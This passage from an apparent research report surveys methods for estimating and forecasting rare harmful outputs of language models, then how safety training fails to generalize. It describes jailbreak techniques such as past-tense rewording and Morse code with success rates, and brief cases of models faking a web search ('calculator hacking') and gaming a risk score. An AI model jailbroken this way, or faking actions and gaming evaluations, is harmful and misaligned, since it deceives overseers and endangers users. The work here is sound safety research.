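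Many of these changes were between refusal and partial compliance. When Larsen used only two labels, the average share of prompts whose answers received different labels fell from 24.9% to between 11.4% and 17.8%, depending on whether partial compliance was counted as refusal or compliance. The kind of request also mattered in a closer study of Llama 3.1 8B, where 89% of prompts about copyrighted text were unstable, meaning that fewer than 16 of 20 answers shared a label, but none of the 15 self-harm prompts were. Larsen suggests that answers vary when it is unclear whether a request is harmful, so instability is a poor measure of severity.

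Even greedy decoding did not always give the same answer, probably because of small rounding differences in the hardware. Llama 3.1 8B produced five identical texts for 73.4% of prompts, and Qwen 2.5 7B for 17.6%. The grader was also inconsistent, giving different labels to identical answers for nine of the 154 Qwen prompts where all five texts matched.

Larsen recommends sampling each prompt at least three times, and more often at high temperatures. He wants to find the label that most answers receive, and three samples are usually enough for that. But the majority label doesn't show rare harm. A prompt that fails 1% of the time still has an acceptable majority label, and three samples would catch a failure only about 3% of the time.

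### Importance sampling

Estimating a very low failure probability by plain sampling takes many outputs. To get within about 20% of the true value, a tester needs roughly 100 failures, which means ten million outputs if the model fails once in 100,000. *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2026) makes the same point about benchmarks on which models already score nearly 100%.

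Angell and colleagues reduced the computation needed by using importance sampling, a standard method for rare events. They used it only to measure the original model, while RePULSe, the method described earlier, weights its samples in a similar way for training.

The researchers first change the model's internal activity as it runs, without retraining it, and blend this altered model with the original to get a version that fails much more often. They sample answers from this version, and a grader identifies the failures. They then weight each failure by the probability that the original model would write that exact text, divided by the probability that the altered version would. They calculate each probability by multiplying the probabilities the model assigns to each token in the text.

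For $k$ samples from the altered model, the estimate is

$$\hat p=\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\frac{p_{\text{original}}(y_i)}{p_{\text{altered}}(y_i)}\,h(y_i)$$

where $h(y_i)$ is 1 if output $y_i$ is a failure and 0 otherwise. The method requires the altered model to be able to produce every output that the original can, which is called the support condition. If the original could write a harmful answer that the altered model could not, no number of samples would reveal it. Blending in the original model ensures that this doesn't happen.

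#### A small example, and how it can go wrong

In an invented example, a prompt has one harmful answer, which the original model gives with probability 0.01% and the altered model with probability 20%. Among 1,000 samples from the altered model, about 200 are harmful. Each harmful sample has a weight of 0.0001/0.2, or 0.0005, so the estimate of the original model's failure rate is 200 × 0.0005/1,000, or 0.01%, which matches the true rate. Plain sampling from the original model would usually find no failures in 1,000 attempts and would need about 2.5 million to match this precision.

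If the original model also gives a second harmful answer with probability 0.01%, but the altered model gives it only 0.001% of the time, the true failure probability rises to 0.02%. In about 99% of tests with 1,000 samples, the second answer never appears, and the estimate stays near 0.01%. In the other 1%, it appears with a weight of 10 and pushes the estimate to about 1%, fifty times too high. Hardly any single test gives the right answer, although the method is unbiased, meaning that its average over many tests is correct.

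Angell and colleagues found that 500 to 1,000 samples from the altered model gave about the same estimates as 10,000 from the original, a 10- to 20-fold reduction. They could estimate probabilities of around 0.01% from 500 samples. Real harmful answers take many forms, which helps explain why the reduction is far smaller than in the first example.

They also tested two open models for flattery and invented facts, using harmless but leading questions. Importance sampling was at least as accurate as plain sampling at every sample size, and its advantage was greater for flattery, the rarer behavior.

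These comparisons check the method only down to about one failure in 10,000, because the researchers used 10,000 plain samples as the reference and left out requests where those samples contained no failure. Some of their estimates are much lower, such as a failure probability of about five in a trillion for Phi-4 on one request, which is too low to confirm by direct sampling. The example above shows how such an estimate could miss an entire kind of failure.

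### Rewording the request

Angell and colleagues used a method that needs less compute, so they could test many wordings of each request. They had another language model, Grok-3, write 25 paraphrases of each of 309 requests. They asked it only to paraphrase, not to look for wordings that would defeat a refusal. The probability of failure often varied by several orders of magnitude between wordings of the same request.

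For one request, which asked how to spread xenophobic attitudes, Phi-4's estimated probability of giving a harmful answer was about one in a million with the original wording and 19% with the worst paraphrase. For Llama-3.1-8B, the estimates were about one in eight million and 28%.

Picking the worst of 25 estimates exaggerates the effect if the estimates are noisy, so the researchers checked with fresh samples. For each request in a subset of 100, they sampled 100 answers to the original wording and 100 to the worst paraphrase.

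| Model | Harmful answer to the original wording | Harmful answer to the worst paraphrase |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 11% | 61% |
| Phi-4 | 5% | 31% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 17% | 64% |

The increase is clearly more than noise. The researchers describe the paraphrases as generally equivalent in meaning, but some soften the request. In one, the user no longer admits to wanting to trick a shop into giving a refund, so a helpful answer is less obviously a failure.

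A developer who repeats one prompt 10,000 times may therefore measure its failure rate precisely and still know little about how the model answers the same question worded differently. The two kinds of rarity described at the start of the report overlap here, because a harmful answer can be unlikely with one wording and common with another that few testers would think to try.

#### Predicting the worst of the unseen wordings

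Angell and colleagues then asked whether estimates for some wordings predict the worst of the others. Let $F(\tau)$ be the share of tested wordings whose failure probability is at most $\tau$. If new wordings come from the same source, the chance that at least one of $n$ has a failure probability above $\tau$ is

$$1-F(\tau)^n$$

If 1% of wordings fail more than a tenth of the time, a set of 100 new wordings has a 63% chance of including at least one of them. The researchers used 30% of their 7,725 paraphrases to make predictions about the other 70%, and the predictions were accurate at several thresholds.

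This test is fairly easy because a random split puts paraphrases of almost every request in both groups, so it mostly tests new wordings of the same requests. The formula also cannot predict failure probabilities higher than any in the tested set without further assumptions about how the tail continues.

### Did fine-tuning make the failure rarer?

Sampling outputs and counting failures is a poor way to measure how much training changed the failure rate when failures are rare both before and after. In *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs*, Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz (2026) fine-tuned Qwen3-8B, an open model, to write programs that always take the same time to compare two secret codes. An output failed if it used an ordinary equality test, whose running time can leak information about the secret. In 2,000 outputs per model, they typically found no failures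 either before or after fine-tuning, so the test could not show whether fine-tuning had helped.

ALE uses the change that fine-tuning made to the model's token probabilities. Call the earlier model $M$ and the fine-tuned model $N$. At each step, for a possible next token $u$, ALE defines a family of distributions

$$\log p_\alpha(u)=\log p_M(u)+\alpha\,[\log p_M(u)-\log p_N(u)]-\log Z_\alpha$$

where $Z_\alpha$ makes the probabilities add up to one. Setting α to −1 gives the fine-tuned model, and 0 gives the earlier one. Positive values continue past the earlier model in the opposite direction from the fine-tuning, so a failure that the fine-tuning suppressed should become more common. The family is called a logit path, after the scores from which a model computes its probabilities. Goodfire's *Discovering Undesired Rare Behaviors via Model Diff Amplification* (2025) had introduced this kind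 of amplification to bring rare behaviours to light.

The researchers found that the logarithm of the failure rate often follows roughly a straight line over part of this path. They can therefore measure the rate where failures are common and extrapolate back to where they are rare. ALE first samples at several values of α without grading anything, and uses the distance from the earlier model's distribution to choose a point before the line bends. It then takes 1,024 graded outputs at that point, α*. The share of failures gives the rate there, $P_*$. The slope $s$ is the average, over those failures, of how fast each one's log-probability changes with α. The estimated rate at another point β is

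$$\hat P(\beta)=\hat P_*\,e^{(\beta-\alpha^*)\,s}$$

In the security example, α* was 4.5, and 124 of the 1,024 outputs (12.1%) were failures. With a hypothetical slope of 1.71, the estimated rate would be about 55 per million before fine-tuning and 10 per million after, an 82% reduction. With a slope of 1.5, the estimates would be 142 and 32 per million, a 78% reduction. The percentage reduction barely changes, but the estimated rate after fine-tuning more than triples, because a small error in the slope grows over the long extrapolation.

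#### How accurate the estimates were

ALE's estimate was within a factor of three of the direct count for 37 of 41 combinations of model and coding task. Failure rates across the 41 combinations were as low as a few in 100,000. That is accurate enough to detect a hundredfold reduction in the failure rate, but not a halving.

Two of the four misses were among the 29 results for short expressions, and the other two were among the 12 for longer functions. Of these last two, the estimate for code that loads untrusted data was only 12% of the direct count, and the estimate for encryption was five times too high. Some of the direct counts were themselves uncertain. The one for loading untrusted data, for example, rested on only eight failures. ALE also gives no estimate when too many of the outputs at α* are failures, which happened for one further pair of models.

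Four of the longer tasks each had one earlier model and one later one, so we can calculate how much rarer the failure became by each method.

| Type of security flaw | Rate before, direct count | Rate after, direct count | Times rarer, direct count | Times rarer, ALE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signature checking (CWE-347) | 1.4% | 0.11% | 13 | 11 |
| Weak encryption (CWE-326) | 0.72% | 0.009% | 80 | 52 |
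| Resource exhaustion (CWE-400) | 2.9% | 0.019% | 153 | 94 |
| Predictable encryption input (CWE-329) | 0.39% | 0.012% | 33 | 125 |

ALE correctly identified a large improvement in all four cases. In the last case, it overstated the improvement nearly fourfold because it made the earlier model look much worse than it was.

#### Comparison with the other methods

ALE builds on logit-path extrapolation. Pernice and Aranguri's *Predicting rare LLM failures with 30× fewer rollouts* (2026) used a less safe variant of Qwen 3 4B to estimate how often the original model showed rare harmful behaviours. This took a thirtieth of the outputs that plain sampling would need. Their method grades outputs at several points on the path and fits a line through the rates. ALE needs grades at only one point, since it gets the slope from the failures' token probabilities. With the same number of graded outputs,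 Reichherzer and colleagues found the single-point slope more accurate than a line fitted to four points. ALE reduces the grading needed, but it still has to generate many ungraded outputs to choose that point.

Importance sampling did better than ALE on short expressions, where each failure takes a single form. A version that used graded outputs to choose its sampling point was typically off by a factor of 1.19, compared with 1.36 for ALE, but it needed about four times as many graded outputs. On longer functions, importance sampling sometimes failed badly. For the fine-tuned model in the last row of the table, the amplified samples included none of the failures found in the direct count. The importance sampling estimate was about 60 times too low, and its narrow confidence interval did not reflect the error. ALE's estimate was 1.3 times the direct count.

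The evidence for ALE comes from one eight-billion-parameter model and narrow fine-tuning for secure code. Parsers and executable tests identified the failures, so the results avoid most of the problems of grading harmful conversation. ALE also depends on the fine-tuning having changed how often the failure occurs. It is therefore least useful for rare harms that human-feedback training left untouched, because reversing that training would not make them more common and there would be no upward slope to extrapolate.

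### What the formal guarantees cover

Nazeri and colleagues compute a lower bound on the probability that a model gives a harmful answer to a prompt, whereas the methods described so far give estimates that may be wrong by an unknown amount. They treat the model's possible answers as a tree that branches at each token. The probability of reaching any branch is the product of the token probabilities leading to it. Their algorithm searches the branches that look most likely to become harmful and adds up the probabilities of the harmful answers it finds. Unexplored branches can only add to this total, so it is a valid lower bound even if the search misses many harmful answers.

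When Llama 3.2 3B was asked how to rob a bank, the highest lower bound on its probability of failure was about 1.3 in a million. Plain sampling with the same computing budget found no failures, so its lower bound was zero. Plain sampling still provided the upper bound, which was about 10% at 95% confidence because the budget covered only a few dozen answers. The true probability could therefore be anywhere in a range spanning nearly five orders of magnitude.

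A guaranteed lower bound on the failure rate can prove that a model can fail on a prompt and supply examples for further training. Approving a release requires an upper bound, which this search does not improve. The guarantee also defines harm as whatever the grader marks as harmful, and in three of the four experiments the grader was a short list of words. The method also assumes that once an answer becomes harmful, it stays harmful whatever follows.

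Davidov, Feldman and colleagues (2026), in *Calibrated Predictive Lower Bounds on Time-to-Unsafe-Sampling in LLMs*, predict a lower bound on how many answers a model will give to a prompt before the first unsafe one. They train a predictor on prompts they have sampled repeatedly, then adjust it on a separate set until its bounds hold for a chosen share of prompts, such as 90%. If a prompt produces no unsafe answer within the sampling budget, they record only that the first one comes later, as medical researchers do for patients who leave a study early.

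If a prompt has a 0.01% chance of failing on each answer and the answers are independent, the first failure comes after 10,000 answers on average, but there is a 10% chance that it comes within about the first 1,050. An ideal 90% bound for that prompt would therefore be close to 1,050. The method's guarantee does not require independent answers, so it can also cover a user who adapts each attempt based on the previous one.

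The 90% is an average over prompts like those used for calibration. It does not hold for each prompt or for a chosen subgroup, such as the prompts that the method rates safest. The bounds could be correct for nearly all ordinary prompts, be wrong for most prompts about self-harm, and still meet the 90% target overall. The bounds can also fail if users' prompts change.

Davidov and colleagues tested the method on 99,442 sentence openings from RealToxicityPrompts, using about 30 million outputs from Llama 3.2 1B and an automated classifier to label toxicity. The bounds held for close to 90% of prompts. Unlike the other methods, this one needs only a model's outputs, so an outside tester with enough sampling access could use it on a closed model.

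### Are there comparable results for frontier models?

No developer appears to have published how often a frontier model, meaning one of the most capable available, fails when the same prompt is repeated. Reichherzer and colleagues cite several direct counts of failures, but none measures this. OpenAI reported that a deception monitor flagged 0.17% of its o1 model's answers to about 100,000 synthetic prompts. Another study found no cases of a particular misbehaviour in 2,800 outputs from a version of o4-mini, which puts the 95% upper bound on its rate at about 0.11%. The GPT-6 Astra system card gives a rate of 0.0% for attempts to get around an automatic review.

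Applying the 74% figure for Llama-3.1-8B to a frontier model would be wrong, because the figures ranged from 17.9% to 99.5% even among the small models, and commercial services often add filters that block some harmful outputs. But if a frontier model did have the same pattern, a test with one answer per prompt could not reveal it.

Developers have the access these methods need, including the models' token probabilities and earlier versions. Long outputs are a harder problem because importance sampling multiplies together one probability ratio per token. A consistent difference of 1% per token becomes a factor of about 21,000 over 1,000 tokens, so a few outputs can dominate the estimate. Angell and colleagues describe how to extend their method to models that reason at length before answering and to multi-turn conversations, but they have not tested either extension. For conversations, a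 developer would also need a realistic model of how users reply.

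## Can failures at deployment scale be forecast from a small test?

Per-prompt failure probabilities describe only the prompts that a developer has tested. Users may send millions of times as many, and some of those will be riskier than any in the test. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), most of whom work at Anthropic, try to predict how much riskier. They extrapolate from the few test prompts with the highest failure probabilities.

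### Why an average can't supply the forecast

Two hypothetical models both give a harmful answer 0.001% of the time on average. The even model fails at that rate on every prompt, while the concentrated model fails half the time on one prompt in 50,000 and never on the rest.

| | Even model | Concentrated model |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of no failures in 1,000 random prompts, one answer each | 99% | 99% |
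| Expected failures in a million random prompts, one answer each | 10 | 10 |
| Highest failure probability among those million prompts | 0.001% | 50% |
| Expected failures if 10,000 people copy a prompt that failed once | 0.1 | 5,000 |

Like the pair described earlier, these models look the same in any test that takes one answer per random prompt, and differ only when people repeat or share prompts.

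A percentage reduction in the average failure rate also doesn't show how failures are distributed across prompts. For the concentrated model, a developer would report the same 82% reduction whether training lowered every bad prompt's failure rate from 50% to 9% or fixed 82% of the bad prompts completely. In the first case, a million prompts would still include about 20 bad ones, and ten tries at any one of them would have a 61% chance of producing a failure. In the second, only three or four bad prompts would remain, but ten tries at any one of them would almost certainly produce a failure.

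### Extending a line from the ten riskiest prompts

Jones and colleagues call their procedure the Gumbel-tail method. It starts with the failure probability $p$ of each test prompt and converts it to a score:

$$\psi=-\ln(-\ln p)$$

Riskier prompts have higher scores. The double logarithm maps the range from 0 to 1 onto the whole number line, so a forecast can't exceed 100%.

The next step is to rank the scores. In a test of $m$ prompts, about $i/m$ of all prompts should score at least as high as the $i$-th highest. Call this share $S$. The researchers take the ten highest scores and fit a straight line by least squares:

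$$\ln S=a\psi+b$$

The slope $a$ is negative because higher scores are rarer. Among $n$ deployment prompts, the riskiest should be roughly the one-in-$n$ prompt, so they set $S=1/n$, solve for the score and convert it back to a probability:

$$\psi_n=-\frac{\ln n+b}{a},\qquad p_n=e^{-e^{-\psi_n}}$$

Suppose that in a test of 1,000 prompts, the riskiest prompt fails once in 10,000 answers, the tenth-riskiest fails once in a million, and the eight prompts ranked between them fall on the line connecting those two. The fit then gives $a=-5.68$ and $b=-19.5$.

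| How rare the prompt is | Score ψ | Failure probability | |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | −2.63 | 0.0001% | measured |
| 1 in 1,000 | −2.22 | 0.01% | measured |
| 1 in 10,000 | −1.81 | 0.2% | forecast |
| 1 in 100,000 | −1.41 | 1.7% | forecast |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | −1.00 | 6.5% | forecast |

The score rises by 0.41 for every tenfold increase in prompts. A test with one answer per prompt would almost certainly have found no failures here, but this trend predicts that a million prompts will include one that fails about once in 15 attempts.

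The straight line comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in a sample. For many kinds of data, the maximum of a large sample approaches one of three distributions. One of these, the Gumbel distribution, implies a straight tail on these axes. Jones and colleagues argue only by analogy that language models should follow the Gumbel pattern rather than the other two, so the case for the method depends on how well it predicts.

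### Three meanings of deployment risk

Jones and colleagues forecast three quantities. Worst-prompt risk, the quantity forecast in the table above, is the highest failure probability among the $n$ deployment prompts. Behaviour frequency is the share of prompts whose failure probability exceeds a chosen threshold. In the example, about one prompt in 51,000 would fail more than 1% of the time.

Aggregate risk is the probability of at least one failure when each deployment prompt gets one answer:

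$$1-\prod_{i=1}^{n}(1-p_i)$$

Aggregate risk, the chance of at least one failure across all prompts, can be high even if no prompt is dangerous by itself. If 500,000 prompts are each sent once, and each has a 1 in 100,000 chance of failing, the aggregate risk is 99.3%. Jones and colleagues saw the same pattern in their experiments. A developer who searches only for prompts that reliably break the model would miss this risk.

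### How accurate the forecasts were

The main experiments used Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and the base models behind them, all of which Anthropic has since replaced. For each of 19 questions about dangerous chemical or biological substances, a model trained to comply with any request wrote 100,000 prompts meant to draw out the answer. The researchers made forecasts from small samples of these prompts and checked the forecasts against much larger samples.

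The researchers compared the Gumbel-tail method with a log-normal method, which fits a bell curve to all the scores. Ordinary prompts therefore largely determine the curve's tail. The errors below are average differences between the base-10 logarithms of the forecast and actual values, so an error of 1 means the forecast was off by a factor of ten.

| Forecast | Test prompts | Deployment prompts | Gumbel-tail error | Log-normal error |
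|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worst-prompt risk | 100 to 1,000 | 10,000 to 90,000 | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Behaviour frequency | 100 to 1,000 | – | 0.8 | 3.7 |
| Aggregate risk | 1,000 | 10,000 to 500,000 | 1.3 | 2.5 |

For worst-prompt risk, the average error of 1.7 orders of magnitude is a factor of about 50. That is much better than the log-normal fit's factor of 250, but still large for a safety decision. The forecasts fell within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, and 86% of the time when forecasting from 900 prompts to 90,000. If the 72% and the 1.7 cover the same forecasts, the other 28% must have missed by a factor of more than 2,000 on average. The method doesn't provide uncertainty estimates, so a developer can't tell which forecasts are likely to be far off. Larger tests reduced the average error, from 2.0 with 100 test prompts to 1.3 with 1,000.

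The direction of the errors is more reassuring, because a reviewer would usually rather overestimate risk than underestimate it. The Gumbel-tail forecasts of worst-prompt risk were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for the log-normal fit.

The researchers built the aggregate-risk deployments by repeatedly drawing from the same 100,000 prompts, which slightly understates the risk in the larger deployments.

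#### The choice of failure

In most of these experiments, "failure" meant that the model produced one particular harmful sentence (or, for behaviour frequency, a key word within it). The researchers could calculate the probability of that output directly from the token probabilities, without sampling. But a model can give the same information in many other wordings, so the probability of one sentence may be far below the probability of a harmful answer. Angell and colleagues call this a limitation of the earlier work and offer their per-prompt estimates from importance sampling as a way to address it.

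Jones and colleagues ran a smaller check on Claude 3.5 Haiku, sampling 100 to 500 answers per prompt and counting any answer that contained the key word. Their forecasts of worst-prompt risk for up to 10,000 prompts were off by a factor of 1.5 on average, while using the highest probability seen in the test as the forecast was off by a factor of three. I suspect the errors were smaller partly because the problem was easier. So few samples can detect only fairly common failures, and a 20% failure rate can't rise more than fivefold.

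The method also worked on questions that involved no malicious user. The researchers had Claude 3.5 Sonnet generate about 100,000 system prompts (a developer's standing instructions to a model). They then measured the probability that the same model, under each prompt, would choose a given kind of option in a multiple-choice question, such as a power-seeking one. When no test prompt had pushed that probability above 50%, the method's average error in forecasting the worst-prompt risk was 0.19, compared with 0.28 for the log-normal fit. The researchers acknowledge that a model's multiple-choice answers may not match what it would do.

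### When the line misses

Ten points give weak support for a line that extends over several orders of magnitude. In the invented example, the line reaches 0.01% at the one-in-1,000 prompt, but chance differences between tests can easily shift that to 0.0016% or 0.037%. If the one-in-100 prompt stays at one failure per million answers, the forecast for 100,000 prompts then becomes 0.085% or 7.6%, a 90-fold range.

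Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, separate this noise from two other sources of error. For the highest deployment score, they write

$$\text{forecast}-\text{actual}\approx T+C-G$$

$T$ is the noise from fitting so few points, and with ten points it pushes forecasts up on average. $C$ comes from curvature in the tail. If very risky prompts are more common than a straight tail implies, $C$ is negative and the forecast is too low. $G$ appears when deployment includes a rare kind of risky prompt that the test happened to lack, and it can only make the forecast too low.

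A larger test reduces noise, but $G$ is a harder problem. About 98% of tests with 1,000 random prompts would contain none of the concentrated model's bad prompts, so every measured probability would be zero and there would be no line to extend. Similarly, a weakness to requests in Morse code could fail to show up in the answers to English ones. Schwarzer and Niekum make the general point that a better forecasting formula won't help if scores on common inputs carry little information about scores on rare ones.

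They also tested forecasts on real prompts, using messages labeled toxic in WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations. They scored each message by the probability that a model's reply would begin with an offensive word. The forecasts were too low here as well, for all eleven models they tested, which ranged from 270 million to 32 billion parameters. In one example, which they chose to illustrate a large error, the forecast from 250 test prompts was about 60 times too low for a set of only 2,050 prompts.

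Jones and colleagues' forecasts were more often too high than too low. One likely reason is that a single model wrote all their prompts for a given substance from the same instructions, so the prompts were probably more alike than real users' messages are. If a small test missed some kind of prompt, that would therefore matter less in their experiments than in deployment.

#### Making a model easier to forecast

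Schwarzer and Niekum propose changing the model instead of the formula. They repeatedly split a set of prompts into a small test and a large mock deployment, forecast the deployment result from the test, and fine-tune the model to reduce the forecast error. Without a safeguard, fine-tuning can reduce the error by making the model riskier, as happened in one of their trials. Their main version therefore lets a score contribute to the update only if that contribution would lower the score.

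In a game where a small model had to keep a password secret, this cut the squared forecast error about 60-fold, while training that simply lowered the risk scores cut it less than sixfold. On the toxic WildChat prompts, a gentler version cut the squared error by a factor of 3.2, so the typical error fell by less than half. The researchers studied models of up to eight billion parameters, and they warn that a model might learn to lower its score without becoming safer, for instance by leaking the password later in its reply.

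If safety training lowers every risk score by the same percentage, the tail of their distribution keeps its shape, so a forecast that was unreliable before training may be just as unreliable afterwards.

### Estimating how often rare inputs occur

In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, Wu and Hilton (2024) study a narrower problem, where estimates can be checked against much more reliable answers. They always took the model's most probable next token, so each input had exactly one output. The probability they estimated for a given token was therefore the share of inputs that would make the model produce it.

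"Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models" tested estimation methods on transformers with one, two and four layers, using eight kinds of artificial input, such as strings of random English words. Each model was first run on about 4.3 billion inputs of each kind to measure how often it output each token. Each method then had only 65,536 runs of the model to estimate the probability of a token that appeared between once in a billion and once in 100,000 outputs. Plain sampling would usually not produce such a token even once in that many runs.

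Importance sampling gave the best estimates. Here it draws unusual inputs more often, rather than unusual outputs as described earlier. One version adjusted each input token separately and did better on the smaller models. Another changed inputs step by step, guided by the model's gradients, and did better on the larger ones, probably because combinations of tokens matter more in larger models.

The alternative, activation extrapolation, can estimate the probability of failure without finding any failures. Its better version records the model's internal state on ordinary inputs and splits each state into two uncorrelated parts. Treating the parts as independent, it pairs every first part with every second part, which turns 65,536 real samples into about 4.3 billion synthetic ones. This beat plain sampling but not importance sampling. Wu and Hilton still think it is worth pursuing because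 importance sampling fails when bad inputs are too hard to find. They also point out that training a model to lower an importance-sampling estimate amounts to adversarial training, whereas activation extrapolation could offer a new way to suppress failures nobody has found.

Wu and Hilton's experiments differ greatly from a real safety test. Their inputs were made of independently drawn tokens, unlike real sentences, and a developer worried about a single token could just filter it out. Before scoring the methods, they also corrected each one's estimates using known answers for other tokens, which a developer would not have for a truly unknown failure. Jones and colleagues studied more realistic prompts and much larger models, but could check their forecasts only against sets of at most 100,000 distinct prompts.

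Later work has extended both lines of research. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) samples adaptively among a model's internal states to produce precise estimates for individual events, which it presents as a complement to Jones and colleagues' forecasts. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) introduces RARETRAP, which needs no access to a model's internals. The method estimates how often prompts trigger a behaviour and describes the regions of prompt space where the worst cases lie.

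### Replaying real conversations before release

All of these forecasts depend on test prompts that are representative of deployment. Jones and colleagues assume that test and deployment prompts come from the same distribution, and suggest approximating it with past queries or a small beta test. OpenAI has since tried using past queries on a large scale.

In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues take recent ChatGPT conversations from users who allow this use of their data and remove identifying information. They cut each conversation off after one of the user's messages and have the unreleased model write the next reply. A model grader then counts failures in 20 categories, including disallowed content and deception about tool use. After release, the researchers run the same grader on real traffic to check the forecast.

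The study covers about 1.3 million conversations from four releases in the GPT-5 series. The researchers fixed their forecasts for GPT-5.4 before looking at its real failure rates, although they had updated the method after that model's release. They made the forecasts for earlier models retrospectively.

Forecast rates were mostly within a factor of two to five of the real ones. For disallowed content whose real rate changed by at least half, replay predicted the direction of change correctly in 12 of 13 cases. OpenAI's standard test on difficult prompts, which uses real messages that had made earlier models fail, was right in seven of the 13, little better than chance. Thirteen cases is a small sample, but the comparison matters because system cards report the standard test, and a lower failure rate on difficult prompts may not mean a lower rate in ordinary use.

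A much simpler method, assuming that GPT-5.4 would fail exactly as often as its predecessor, gave forecasts that were about as good as replay's overall. Replay was more accurate for 11 of the 20 categories. Failure rates had changed by at least half in 11 categories, and replay was more accurate for eight of those. It therefore seems most useful when a new model behaves differently from the old one, which is also when a developer most needs a forecast.

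Replay's worst miss was on "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had searched for something. Replay predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. Most of the largest errors came from differences between the replay software and the live service, not from changes in what users asked. With a perfect copy of the live service, the largest remaining error would have been about 2.5-fold. The service is hardest to copy when a model uses outside tools, because the replay must produce realistic responses from those tools. In a separate test on coding tasks, OpenAI had another model simulate the tools, and a model judge could not tell the simulated sessions from real ones.

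Outside researchers can't use OpenAI's private logs, but they can replay conversations from WildChat. Although these conversations date from 2023 and 2024, forecasts based on them were off by a factor of only 2.4 on average, compared with 1.8 for forecasts based on recent ChatGPT traffic.

Replay makes the prompts realistic but doesn't make rare failures easier to count. A failure that occurs once in 10 million replies has about a 90% chance of never appearing in a million replays. At ChatGPT's July 2025 volume of 18 billion messages a week, it would happen about 1,800 times a week. Williams and colleagues suggest oversampling risky conversations and correcting for this afterwards, much as importance sampling does. A developer could also apply Jones and colleagues' method to more realistic prompts by measuring per-prompt failure probabilities on replayed conversations and extrapolating from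 them. But if a new model can do things that its predecessor couldn't, old conversations may contain no prompts that would trigger the resulting failures.

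## Does the reduction hold for prompts and situations unlike those tested?

The forecasts in the last section assume that test prompts resemble the deployment distribution, the mix of prompts and situations in real use. If the test leaves out even an uncommon kind of prompt, the reported reduction can be much too high. In the invented example below, training cuts the failure rate from 5% to 0.9% on the kinds of prompt in the test but has no effect on an untested kind, on which the model fails half the time.

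| Untested kind, as a share of real prompts | Failure rate before | Failure rate after | Real reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 5.0% | 0.9% | 82% |
| 2% | 5.9% | 1.9% | 68% |
| 10% | 9.5% | 5.8% | 39% |

The developer would report 82% in every row. How far the real reduction falls short depends on how well the training generalizes.

### Two proposed causes

Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt (2023), in *Jailbroken*, proposed two reasons why safety training fails on some prompts.

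Safety training can fail because of what researchers call competing objectives. Developers train a model to predict text, follow instructions and refuse harmful requests, and a user can write a prompt that makes these aims conflict. If the training to follow instructions affects the response more than the training to refuse, the model complies with the harmful request.

The other is mismatched generalization. A model's first stage of training covers far more kinds of text than its safety training does, so the model may be able to answer a request in a form that it never learned to refuse. GPT-4's response to Morse code, described at the start of the report, fits this account. The policy-gradient formula also fits, because it averages over the training prompts. A kind of prompt missing from them contributes nothing to the average, so the model's behaviour on it depends entirely on generalization.

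To test these ideas, Wei and colleagues built attacks on GPT-4, the model with the 82% reduction, and on Anthropic's Claude v1.3. They used 32 prompts from the developers' red-teaming, including all 16 harmful examples that OpenAI used to evaluate GPT-4 in its report. They added 317 new prompts that neither model would answer when asked plainly. The attacks succeeded on more than 96% of the prompts, including all 32 from the developers.

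The 82% figure can still be correct, because it describes a different set of prompts. But GPT-4's refusals of plain requests were poor predictors of how it would respond to the same requests in a hostile form. The researchers counted any on-topic answer as a successful attack without checking its accuracy, so some answers may have been useless to an attacker.

They also argue that larger models won't solve the problem. Competing objectives come from what the training rewards, which doesn't change with size. Mismatched generalization could get worse, because a larger model has more abilities that its safety training has to cover.

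The two causes are plausible, and attacks designed around them worked, but other explanations could predict the same successes. *A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2025) calls them a "prominent hypothesis" and says the reasons for these failures are not understood well enough. *EvalSafetyGap* (Ulurmak and Kurban, 2026), a survey of 373 studies, also treats as a hypothesis the idea that safety training changes a model's outputs without fully changing its internal representations.

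### A change of tense

Simple changes to a prompt can also make a model much more likely to comply with harmful requests. In *Does Refusal Training in LLMs Generalize to the Past Tense?*, Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2024) had a language model rewrite 100 harmful requests as questions about the past. GPT-4o gave harmful answers to 1% of the direct requests and to 57% of the past-tense versions on the first try. With 20 rewritten versions of each request, it gave a harmful answer to at least one version for 88% of the requests.

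The fair comparison is between 1% and 57%, because the 88% includes the effect of repeated attempts. The 88% also depends on the grader, since GPT-4 produced that figure and two other graders gave 65% and 73%.

The past tense had a stronger effect than the future tense. Within 20 attempts, Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave harmful answers to 53% of requests about the past and 5% of those about the future. The researchers suggest that the training data may contain more harmful requests about the future, or that models treat historical questions as more benign. Some historical questions are more benign, so part of the increase may reflect a reasonable distinction that the models applied too broadly.

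They then tried to close the gap in GPT-3.5 Turbo by fine-tuning it on refusals of past-tense versions of 50 requests, mixed with ordinary conversations. They tested it on the other 50.

| Refusals as a share of the fine-tuning data | Past-tense requests answered harmfully | Borderline but harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | 74% | 3% |
| 2% | 24% | 6% |
| 5% | 0% | 22% |
| 10% | 2% | 32% |
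| 30% | 0% | 61% |

Refusals generalized well to new requests once the training data included past-tense examples. The measured rates of zero harmful answers come from only 50 test requests, so by the rule of three the true rate could still be nearly 6%. Adding the examples also made the model less useful, and it depended on someone having noticed that the model failed to refuse past-tense requests.

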